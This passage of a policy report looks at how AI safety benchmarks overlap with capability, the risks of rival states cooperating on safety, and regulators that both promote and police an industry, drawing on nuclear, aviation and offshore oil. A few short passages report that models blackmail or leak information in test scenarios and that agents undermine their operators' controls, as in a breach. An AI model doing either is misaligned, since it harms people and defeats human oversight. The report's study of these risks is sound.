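Capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability or computing power. A company could therefore train a larger model, score better on these tests and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice they called safetywashing. They recommended that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

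A safety test also overlaps with capability if its scores have a strong negative correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues considered the weapons-knowledge test resistant to safetywashing because a company cannot raise its score just by making the model more capable. But the test ranked models in nearly the reverse order of their general ability, so anyone who saw the scores could guess fairly well which models were strongest. A government that shared such results with a rival would reveal information about capabilities as well as hazards.

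Larger and newer studies have partly confirmed this. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and focused on the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability tests than with one another. BBQ-accuracy, often the only bias test that companies report for recent commercial models, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

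Two safety properties in that study were distinct from capability: refusing harmful requests and not refusing harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. A regulator that required more refusals would therefore be requiring something other than capability, but developers' products might become less useful as a result.

Desai and colleagues also compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, and found that two benchmarks were more likely to rank models alike if another AI model graded the answers to both than if both tested the same concept. They caution that weak agreement between safety tests does not prove that the tests are bad, since it may reflect the variety within a concept such as bias.

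For AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, the overlap between safety and capability scores depends on the metric. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark on which a model reads records of agents' actions and labels them safe or unsafe. Accuracy averaged over both kinds of record correlated at +0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised correlated with MMLU at only +0.16. Under R-Judge's headline metric, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

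More knowledgeable models also tended to do worse in fictional scenarios that gave them an incentive to blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding such conduct was −0.44. The samples were small, which can make correlations unreliable. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but it disappeared when they compared 18. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites several other benchmarks with preliminary evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more. By contrast, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, finds that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than general gains in capability would predict.

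These studies compare finished models, so they can't show directly whether a particular safety technique makes models more capable. They do show that a safety score is a poor basis for a legal boundary between the two agendas. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose correlation with capability, measured by the method of Ren and colleagues, stayed below a threshold. The choice of metric or grader might determine who qualified. Rules about conduct avoid much of this difficulty, because an agency can check whether a company reported an incident or secured its model without settling what a safety benchmark measures.

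### Safety work that rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues examined the overlap from the perspective of two rival states. They identified four risks of cooperating on safety research: it might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than one's own state, expose sensitive information, or let the rival do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They judged how serious each risk was in four areas of work.

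Common protocols, such as agreed safety procedures and definitions, carried minimal risk on every count because they mostly codify what both sides already know. Research on verification (methods for checking claims about an AI system or a data centre) also carried minimal risk of advancing capabilities. It carried up to moderate risk of exposing secrets or letting a rival plant a backdoor, although open development with rewards for finding flaws could reduce the backdoor risk. Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations were riskier, because computing clusters can serve harmful projects as well as safety research, and tests for weapons or hacking ability draw on knowledge that governments guard.

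The ratings came from experts, none of whom listed a Chinese affiliation, so the Chinese government might rate some of the risks differently. There is some evidence that technical cooperation can continue during a rivalry. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, while cooperation between the two governments has been much more limited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from several regions, also argues that competitors gain from sharing some work on verification, risk-management standards and risk evaluation.

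### Testing five rules

A rule is easy to separate if the answer to each of these questions is no:

- Does it shift relative advantage between countries or companies?
- Does applying it or checking compliance reveal secrets?
- Does it need an instrument that belongs to another agenda?

The answers below are judgements, and several differ depending on whether the rule applies within one country or between rivals.

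| Rule | Shifts advantage? | Reveals secrets? | Needs another agenda's instrument? | Can it stand alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Little | Not as a promise; yes if anyone inspects | Yes, military command | Only as a promise |
| Incident reporting | Little | Some, depending on the contents of a report | No at home; security officials may have to help abroad | Yes, for the most part |
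| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Some | Yes, in both the tests and the results | Partly, classified expertise | Yes at home, with help; methods only abroad |
| Protection of model weights | Little at home; yes between countries | Not through general standards; yes through details of defences | Partly, counter-intelligence | Yes at home; general standards only abroad |
| Limits on the pace of automated AI research | Yes, greatly | Yes, computing power and internal progress | Yes, control over chips | No |

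**Human control of nuclear launch.** In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is easy to keep as long as neither country wants to give that decision to a machine. A country that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might find it harder to keep, since automatic retaliation could look like protection.

Accounts differ on how much the two leaders settled. Bucknall and colleagues write that the leaders also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control, whereas Zhao lists AI in nuclear command systems among the subjects on which governments have yet to agree a position. Only the armed forces can carry out such a commitment, and verifying it would mean opening some of a country's most secret systems to inspection. The agreement is therefore a case of delinking, in that the two leaders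 settled one defence question without waiting for the others or needing a separate safety body.

**Incident reporting.** A duty to report serious incidents is the easiest of the five to separate, at least within one country, because it applies to anyone who has an incident and an agency can receive reports without controlling chips or weapons. AP lists mandatory reporting among the leading proposals in Congress. Reporting still has some effect on competition, because a report may reveal what an unreleased model can do, and a company or country that reports honestly may look worse than one that hides its failures. Keeping reports confidential would reduce both problems.

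The main difficulty between governments is deciding what counts as an incident. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with a common definition, then specifying how serious an incident has to be and who should receive which information. The investor Stephen Wu pointed out in The Straits Times that when the United States and China agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, it was still unclear whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify. The same article cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would assure the other that an AI agent inside its infrastructure was not part of a deliberate attack. A safety agency could pass on a warning about the agent, but the assurance would probably have to come from someone who could speak for the country's military and intelligence services.

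**Tests for dangerous capabilities.** Testing is harder to separate because a good test has to bring out the most a model can do. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which testers use but which also improves performance on many tasks. A precise test of hacking ability also gives a target to a developer who wants a model that can hack. Defence and intelligence agencies often have the expertise needed to write tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks, which helps explain why Gottheimer's bill gives the work to the NSA. A civilian safety body could still run the tests domestically if those agencies had to assist it and could not change its findings.

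Safety test results are also sensitive between rivals. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials think safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. They offered this as a reason for Washington to take part, but it could also lead Beijing to say little. Governments can share methods more easily than findings. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release, a much smaller commitment than exchanging results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests using independent auditors as intermediaries, since competing governments are unlikely to give each other deep access. Both sides would have to trust the auditor, whose access to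 both countries' models would make it an obvious target for spies.

**Protection of model weights.** Weights are the files that hold a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Within one country, a security standard for weights mainly imposes costs on the companies whose models are worth stealing, but it also favours the leading country over its rivals. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that the industry pace its development. Zhao notes that Amodei's essay paired this proposal with preventing weight theft and blocking chip sales to China, partly to preserve the American lead. The Chinese government is therefore likely to weigh the competitive effect of such measures along with their safety benefits.

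Both countries would still gain from keeping weights away from criminals and terrorists. Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could develop common security standards while each kept its own defences secret, as countries already do with cryptography standards. A rule requiring developers to secure their weights would either exempt open models, whose weights are published, or forbid their release. Forbidding release would be a major decision about trade and industry.

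A limit on the pace of automated AI research would restrict how quickly companies use AI systems to build better ones. The safety argument for it is that AI may speed up capability research more than safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests this could happen partly because safety is harder to measure. But a country that adopts a limit alone risks falling behind its rivals, and an agreement among several countries would need a way to deal with cheating.

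*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pact in which two leading countries pause work on capabilities and continue safety research. The pact can hold as long as neither country has to spend more on monitoring the other for secret capabilities work than the pact is worth to it. In the worked example, it can hold until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but it cannot hold at all if monitoring costs twice as much. The dates depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check, but the sensitivity to monitoring costs is plausible. Effective monitoring would probably require information about data centres and internal progress, which governments and companies prefer to keep secret.

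The limit would also have to govern the use of chips. In the model used by *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), capability and safety research draw on the same computing power. A laboratory at full speed uses half of its computing power for capability research and 5% for safety. If it pauses capability research, safety research can continue, so the laboratory knows more about how to avoid harm when it reaches each later stage. But it also spends more months at each stage with hazardous models in use, so slower development adds risks of its own. Any such limit decides what a country's most valuable computers may do, which is obviously also a matter of capability policy.

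A safety track could not impose a limit on the pace of AI development, but it could still prepare for one. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research among the work that is easier for rivals to share, and if it made monitoring cheaper, an agreement to limit the pace could last longer. The leaders responsible for chips and defence would still decide whether to accept such an agreement, and they would probably want it to include terms on both.

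## Regulators that also promote an industry: evidence from nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil

Governments have often given safety regulation to an agency with a dual mandate, meaning that it must also promote the industry. The United States did this with nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil, and Japan put its nuclear inspectors inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Both countries later separated the two jobs, at least partly, and usually after a disaster. The results support separation less clearly than its advocates tend to assume.

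### Why a promotional duty may weaken safety

A regulator that promotes an industry is usually suspected of growing too friendly with its companies, but Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that it can neglect some of its goals even without such friendliness. A legislature cannot watch everything an agency does, so it rewards or punishes what it can measure, by raising the agency's budget, widening its powers or calling its head to an unpleasant hearing. Officials therefore put more effort into goals that are easy to measure, and neglect goals that are hard to measure and get in the way of the others. Biber draws on economic models of how firms reward employees, and argues that this can happen even if officials want exactly what the legislature wants, as long as the legislature isn't sure that they do.

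A regulator that also promotes its industry can count licences issued or barrels pumped, but it cannot count the accidents it prevents. Suppose its inspectors halve the yearly chance of a major accident, from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten years without an accident would be about 90% with the inspectors and 82% without them. A budget committee could therefore learn very little from ten accident-free years about whether the inspectors were worth their salaries, but everyone would notice ten years without a new licence. So money and ambitious staff will probably move towards licensing.

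A dual mandate can also hide the trade-off between promoting an industry and regulating it. If two offices of the same agency disagree about a hazard, their common head can settle the matter before outsiders hear of it, whereas one of two separate agencies could complain to Congress or the press.

Promoting an industry and regulating its safety do not always conflict. Biber distinguishes tasks that make each other easier from tasks that make each other harder, and only the second kind causes the distortion. For example, safety helps airlines sell tickets, but a long safety review delays the sale of a new aircraft.

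Biber compares several remedies, each with its own cost:

| Remedy | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Take the decision back | Congress or the president decides | They delegated the work because they lacked the time |
| Split the agency | Each goal gets an agency of its own | Often not feasible when the goals are intertwined |
| Require better measurement | The agency must collect information on the neglected goal | Staff may resist a change of mission |
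| Let another agency comment | An outside agency argues for the neglected goal | The deciding agency can ignore the advice |
| Let another agency block | An outside agency must find that a minimum standard is met | Delay, lawsuits and other costs |

*Public Agencies As Lobbyists* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2005) introduced the idea of agencies that argue for a neglected goal. Biber thinks these agencies' comments can matter even without legal force, because they may persuade the deciding agency or embarrass it into measuring the goal better. Giving an outside agency the power to block a decision is more demanding. Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service to make sure their actions do not wipe out a species, and private groups can sue to enforce this.

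Recent AI bills use both methods. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Commerce Department comment on a shutdown, while Gottheimer's bill would let the National Security Agency block a release under certain conditions.

### The Atomic Energy Commission and its successor

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote civilian nuclear power and keep it safe. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, describes allegations in the 1960s and early 1970s that the AEC's safety programmes were not rigorous enough to prevent a meltdown or limit the harm from one. Congress responded, before any such disaster occurred, with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Act dissolved the AEC, gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and gave its promotional work to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

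The split changed the law more than it changed who led the regulator. Four of the first five NRC commissioners had AEC experience (Geiger 2026, *The transformation of the NRC*). The split also did not prevent the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Presidents could still influence the commission through its chairman. Jimmy Carter replaced Joseph Hendrie as chairman after the accident, and Ronald Reagan restored him in 1981, apparently because licensing had slowed. But no president dismissed a sitting commissioner for half a century, and only three commissioners resigned early between 1977 and 2010.

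Since 2024 the NRC has regained a role in promoting nuclear power without being merged with another agency. The bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the commission to facilitate the use of civilian nuclear technology while protecting public health and safety. In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered it to rewrite its regulations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) describes the aim as balancing safety concerns with the benefits of nuclear energy for the economy and national security. The order also set deadlines for licensing decisions, including 18 months for an application to build and operate a reactor.

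The following month Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner. The Supreme Court has since upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

Other changes have made disputes over safety harder to see. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that a White House office now reviews draft rules before the public can read them, and that the president settles any disagreement between the office and the NRC. An Energy Department adviser sits on a committee that steers the NRC's reform. Three serving officials told Camacho that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House. He also notes that some of the pressure for faster licensing comes from technology investors, at a time when AI companies need new sources of electricity.

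In October 2026 the NRC began letting licence applicants reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, critics feared this would bypass civilian oversight, but the commission promised to keep evaluating each project independently. In November the NRC narrowed the work of its outside safety advisers. They would lose their authority to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

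The NRC's defenders say it had become an obstacle to useful reactors. Its present chairman, Ho Nieh, says "enabling" nuclear power means matching the rules to actual risks, with no shortcuts on safety. In March 2026 the NRC finished a licensing framework for new reactor types 21 months before its legal deadline. But three former chairs warn in *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator* (Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve, 2025) that the White House's changes may have dangerous unintended consequences. The NRC also lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff in 2025.

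It is too early to tell whether reactors will be less safe as a result, but the episode shows that assigning promotion to a separate agency offers limited protection. The 1974 division is still law, but a president who can choose the commissioners, dismiss them and review their rules can bring promotional aims back into the regulator.

### The Federal Aviation Administration and the 737 MAX

In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. That October Congress cut back the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) duty to promote aviation and made safety and security its highest priorities. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, later faulted the FAA as well as the airline and its maintenance contractor.

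Congress did not remove the duty entirely. Biber quotes the statute as it stood in 2000, which still required the FAA's head to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce". Thirteen years after the reform, he used the FAA as an example of an agency with conflicting goals.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The FAA had approved the aircraft, but Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf had done much of the checking. American law had let manufacturers' staff do this work since long before 1996. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

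The FAA kept part of its promotional duty, so the 737 MAX case is not evidence of how a regulator without one would have behaved. But any agency that relied on Boeing's engineers to check the plane, and on Boeing's pilots to explain it, would have been vulnerable whatever its legal purpose. In December 2020, Congress addressed this dependence more directly by requiring the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and barring their managers from interfering with that work.

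### Japan after Fukushima

Before 2011 Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Carrigan recounts that critics said the agency was close to power companies because it was part of the ministry, and that the prime minister, Naoto Kan, called for the agency to be separated from the ministry. By August the government had announced plans to merge the agency with an advisory safety commission and move it to the Environment Ministry.

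Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012 as a commission attached to the Environment Ministry, with more independence than an ordinary department. In November 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, at the Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. The refusal showed that it was willing to impose a large loss on a power company. But a 2023 law had narrowed its responsibilities by giving the industry ministry the decision on whether reactors may run for more than 40 years. The authority now judges only whether they are safe enough to do so.

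### The Minerals Management Service, split and rejoined

The US Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 to lease the seabed to oil companies, oversee the safety of their rigs and collect their royalties. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing millions of barrels of oil. Barack Obama blamed "a scandalously close relationship" between the oil companies and their regulator. Within about a month of the explosion, Interior announced that it would break up MMS. It moved royalty collection to a separate office in October 2010, and a year later it divided leasing and safety between two new bureaus.

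Carrigan disputes the common view that MMS neglected safety because it wanted revenue. According to a GW Regulatory Studies Center review of his 2017 book, which grew out of his dissertation, he found that MMS had deliberately kept its royalty work apart from its safety work because the agency's founders believed that revenue collection had suffered when the two were close. The separation left MMS unable to coordinate them well, which mainly damaged revenue collection.

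Carrigan found a greater danger in combining leasing with safety. To the extent that MMS neglected safety, he attributes this to political and public pressure for more drilling during the agency's last fifteen years. That pressure affected the safety staff as well as those who sold the leases, because the two groups worked closely together.

On 10 July 2026 the Department of the Interior reunited offshore leasing and safety regulation in a new Marine Minerals Administration. Its *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* argues that the separate leasing and safety bureaus duplicated leadership, computer systems and support staff. It also says that reviews attributed the Deepwater Horizon disaster mainly to companies' operational failures, and that the safety rules adopted since then remain in force. Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM* quotes an offshore industry association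 as saying that having two agencies administer the same law can cause inconsistencies and delays.

Senator Martin Heinrich and Representative Jared Huffman, both Democrats, asked Congress's watchdog to investigate whether the merger would weaken safety oversight. Their letter says that about 95% of offshore production now takes place in deep water, where the risks are greater (EIN Presswire, *Ranking Members Heinrich and Huffman Lead Call for Investigation*). Former investigators have also warned that the merger could harm oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

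Interior points to the companies' failures, but a better regulator might have caught them. Interior also kept royalty collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest. If Carrigan is right, Interior has rejoined the two jobs where promotion can most easily override safety, and has kept apart the two whose separation caused the worst coordination problems.

The reversal fits what Carrigan calls a costly cycle, in which governments combine agencies to improve coordination, split them after a failure, and may later combine them again. It was also easy to carry out because Interior had divided the bureaus by a secretary's order, so a later secretary could reunite them the same way, without a vote in Congress.

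### Do dual mandates fail more often?

Stories about failed regulators can't show whether dual mandates fail more often than other arrangements, because they leave out agencies that avoided disaster. Carrigan therefore compared a broad set of US federal agencies. He counted an agency as a "multiple-purpose regulator" if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as research, lending or services to the public. This category is broader than agencies with dual mandates, because the other programme need not promote the regulated industry.

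He measured performance with scores that the White House budget office gave between 2002 and 2008 to the 1,062 federal programmes in his database. He used only the part of each score that reflected results, and combined the programme scores into one figure per agency, giving more weight to programmes with more money. On a scale from 0 to 100, agencies averaged about 55 and ranged from 2.5 to 93. Some of his comparisons controlled for an agency's funding, its political leaning and the department it belonged to.

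Agencies that combined regulation with other work did worse on average than agencies that only regulated and agencies that did not regulate at all. Having many tasks does not fully explain the difference, because agencies that combined several kinds of non-regulatory work usually did no worse than others. But the agencies that combined regulation with other work did about equally badly at both. If they had sacrificed safety to promotion, their promotional programmes should have done better than their regulatory ones.

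Carrigan also looked for an explanation in surveys of federal employees. Staff at these agencies were less likely to know how their work related to the agency's goals. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, he concluded that this explained part of the problem but was not the most important cause.

The scores are limited evidence about safety because they record how far programmes met their stated goals, and a regulator can meet its goals for years before a disaster. Congress may also give mixed duties to agencies whose work is already difficult, and that difficulty would lower their scores with or without the mixed duties. Comparing different agencies at one time also cannot show what would happen if Congress split one of them.

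Carrigan argues that combining regulation with a competing mission can sometimes be better than separating them, especially when the underlying tasks need close coordination. The Federal Reserve is one example. After the financial crisis, critics said that its responsibility for monetary policy distracted it from supervising banks. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, stressed the expertise it had built up, and defenders added that contact with banks gave it data it needed for monetary policy. Congress left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve but created a vice chairman to take charge of it. Congress also set up a consumer protection bureau within the Federal Reserve, headed by a separate presidential appointee.

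### Which lessons apply to AI

Biber's measurement problem applies to AI almost unchanged. An AI agency can report how many models it tested and how quickly, but nobody can count the attacks or loss-of-control accidents that its tests prevented. If the agency also had to promote the industry, its officials would have good reason to favour speed. Legislators could reduce this distortion by asking for a better measure of safety work. For instance, an outside team could plant faults in models and count how many the agency's testers found.

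In AI policy too, a separation that rests on a minister's order can be reversed as quickly as the offshore one was. The US AI testing centre was in a similar position when a commerce secretary renamed it in 2025. A statute offers more protection, but the NRC's recent history suggests that it should also specify who appoints the agency's leaders and who sees draft rules before publication. In the United States, *Trump v. Slaughter* limits how far Congress can protect those leaders from dismissal.

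Carrigan's argument about coordination helps identify which jobs are worth separating. Officials who fund AI research or help companies export their products have little need to work daily with safety testers, so separating them should do little harm. Chip-export officials and intelligence agencies, however, hold information that the testers may need, so a separate safety agency would need a legal right to it. Without that right, the separation could leave the agency less able to judge hazards. Governments creating new AI bodies at least avoid some of the disruption of breaking up an old one.

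The nuclear precedent is less useful on expertise. In 1974 Congress could draw on specialists already in government, and only about a fifth of all NRC commissioners since then had previously worked in the nuclear industry. Most specialists in frontier models work for the companies that build them, and those companies also control access to unreleased models. An AI regulator with no promotional duty could still, like the FAA with the 737 MAX, approve a product that only the manufacturer fully understood. To avoid this, it would need its own technical staff and the power to examine unreleased models and question the engineers who built them. The FRONTIER Act would have outside verifiers check a company's product rather than the company's own employees, but a verifier that depends on developers for business may still hesitate to fail them.

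The older regulators also worked too slowly for AI. Congress asked the NRC in 2019 for a licensing framework for new kinds of reactor, and the commission completed it in March 2026, which was ahead of schedule. AI companies release new models every few months, so detailed technical rules written at that speed would be out of date before they took effect. Several generations of models would come out even within the 18-month deadline that Trump set for reactor licences. A legislature could instead put the basic duties in law and let the agency revise its tests as models change. This would also make it easier for political leaders to weaken the tests, so the agency should have to publish each revision and explain the reasons for it.

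## Where governments place their AI safety bodies

Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes only in November 2023. Unlike nuclear and aviation regulators, which have decades of inspections and accidents behind them, AI safety bodies are too new to compare by their results. They already differ in which ministry houses them, what they must promote under their founding texts, whether they can compel anyone, and who can overrule them.

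| Body | Home | What it has to promote | Power to compel | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, formerly CAISI (US) | Commerce Department, within the standards agency NIST | American innovation and dominance in AI standards | None | The commerce secretary and the president |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | White House, under the Director of National Intelligence | American leadership in AI | None reported | The president |
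| AI Security Institute (UK) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Nothing directly, but ministers present its work as a support for growth | None | The technology secretary |
| AI Office (EU) | The European Commission's digital department | Development and use of trustworthy AI | Yes, over developers of general-purpose models | The Commission and, on appeal, the EU's courts |
| Cyberspace Administration (China) | Communist Party and central government | Development of generative AI, along with security | Yes, over services open to the public | The party leadership |
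| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | A technology agency under the industry ministry | Safe use of AI | None | The ministries behind it |

None of these bodies is fully separate from the promotion of AI, because each either has to promote AI itself or answers to someone who does. Only the European and Chinese bodies have any power to compel developers.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration put the US AI Safety Institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. NIST does not regulate companies, and the institute could test unreleased models only if their developers agreed, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August 2024.

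In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, although the institute's guidelines had always been voluntary. The institute's strategy of 2024 and Lutnick's statement set out different missions:

| | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
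| Purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Test commercial AI systems, improve their security and support American innovation |
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| Work abroad | Cooperate with other countries' safety institutes | Guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure American dominance in AI standards |

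CAISI continued much of the testing, including for dangerous capabilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and kept the voluntary agreements with developers. But Lutnick dropped individual rights from the mission and did not name loss of control among his examples of demonstrable risks. He also gave the centre work that belongs to the trade and capability agendas, including reports on how American AI compares with adversaries' AI.

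CAISI's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025, served several agendas. CAISI reported that the models performed worse than American ones and that attackers could much more easily trick them into following malicious instructions. Any buyer would want to know about the security weakness, but the performance comparison mainly interests competitors. Even if CAISI's tests are sound, foreign governments may doubt that a body with a duty to defend American dominance can judge Chinese products impartially.

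### The American centre in 2026

The administration hired a new director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget and a tenth of what the draft Great American AI Act would provide. By August it had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

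Testing has also become harder. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. When an agent books a flight, for example, older methods check only whether it booked the right one. They miss serious mistakes made along the way, so testers need to examine every step. That takes more staff and computing power than checking answers, and probably more cooperation from the developer.

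Donald Trump gave the most sensitive decisions about frontier models to the National Security Agency (NSA). Under his order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the NSA's director decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) design those tests and must consult the Commerce Department through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But the order does not list NIST or the Commerce Department among those the NSA director consults about a particular model.

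Developers may then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or approval. Gottheimer's bill would require a similar arrangement.

The civilian centre continued to work on loss of control. In October 2026 it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they concern agents that undermine their operators' controls without being instructed to, as happened in the Hugging Face breach. The three agencies advise developers to shut down the unwanted behaviour, confirm that it is contained before the agents resume work, and notify the government. This guidance is useful to developers, but unlike the earlier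 reports, it does not tell the public how a particular model behaved.

On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications and in documents without the force of statute. The centre, CAISI, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, two former officials speaking anonymously told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

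CAISSI is also close to promotional work within NIST. NIST (2026) announced in August that it was joining the Genesis Mission, a national programme to accelerate AI innovation, and that its Centers for AI in Manufacturing and Critical Infrastructure would carry out the two projects. This division keeps CAISSI's testers out of the programme. However, NIST's head is responsible for that programme and is also CAISSI's acting director, so any dispute between the two goes to the same person.

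### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. It covers AI in general, not only systems far more capable than people, because its name follows the new official vocabulary. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump also named as members Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

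Trump told the Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and to protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans. These two aims are only presidential instructions, whereas a dual mandate is strictly a legal duty, but they can conflict in the same way. If tests showed that a new model could disable power stations, delaying its release might protect Americans but also reduce an American company's lead by several months.

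The White House announced few details, so most public information about the Force's charter comes from the press. *مفاجأة ترامب في واشنطن*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the Force must plan for threats to society while preventing excessive regulation that would hinder innovation and weaken competition. The article also lists Vice President JD Vance, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

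According to Hindustan Times, the Force's remit covers risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply, as well as biological threats. The Force will also consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. It has 120 days to report to Trump, so its report would be due around 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. The report must cover the possible consequences of excessive regulation as well as the risks of AI.

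Clayton sees less conflict between the two aims, because he treats leadership as a form of protection. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). Al Bayan reports his reasoning that falling behind would increase both known and unknown risks, especially from adversaries, and that being first would leave the United States better able to deal with them. This argument makes sense if the threat is a hostile government using its own models to attack American networks. It does much less to address accidents and loss of control in American laboratories, which may become more likely if the laboratories hurry to stay ahead.

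Clayton has also rejected a pause in AI development because other countries would continue, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. He has spent his career in corporate law, financial regulation and prosecution, and formerly chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator. That experience may matter more than his current post if the Force recommends rules. Hindustan Times reports that he has cited the risk-management models of the Commission and the Federal Reserve, both of which can compel companies to act.

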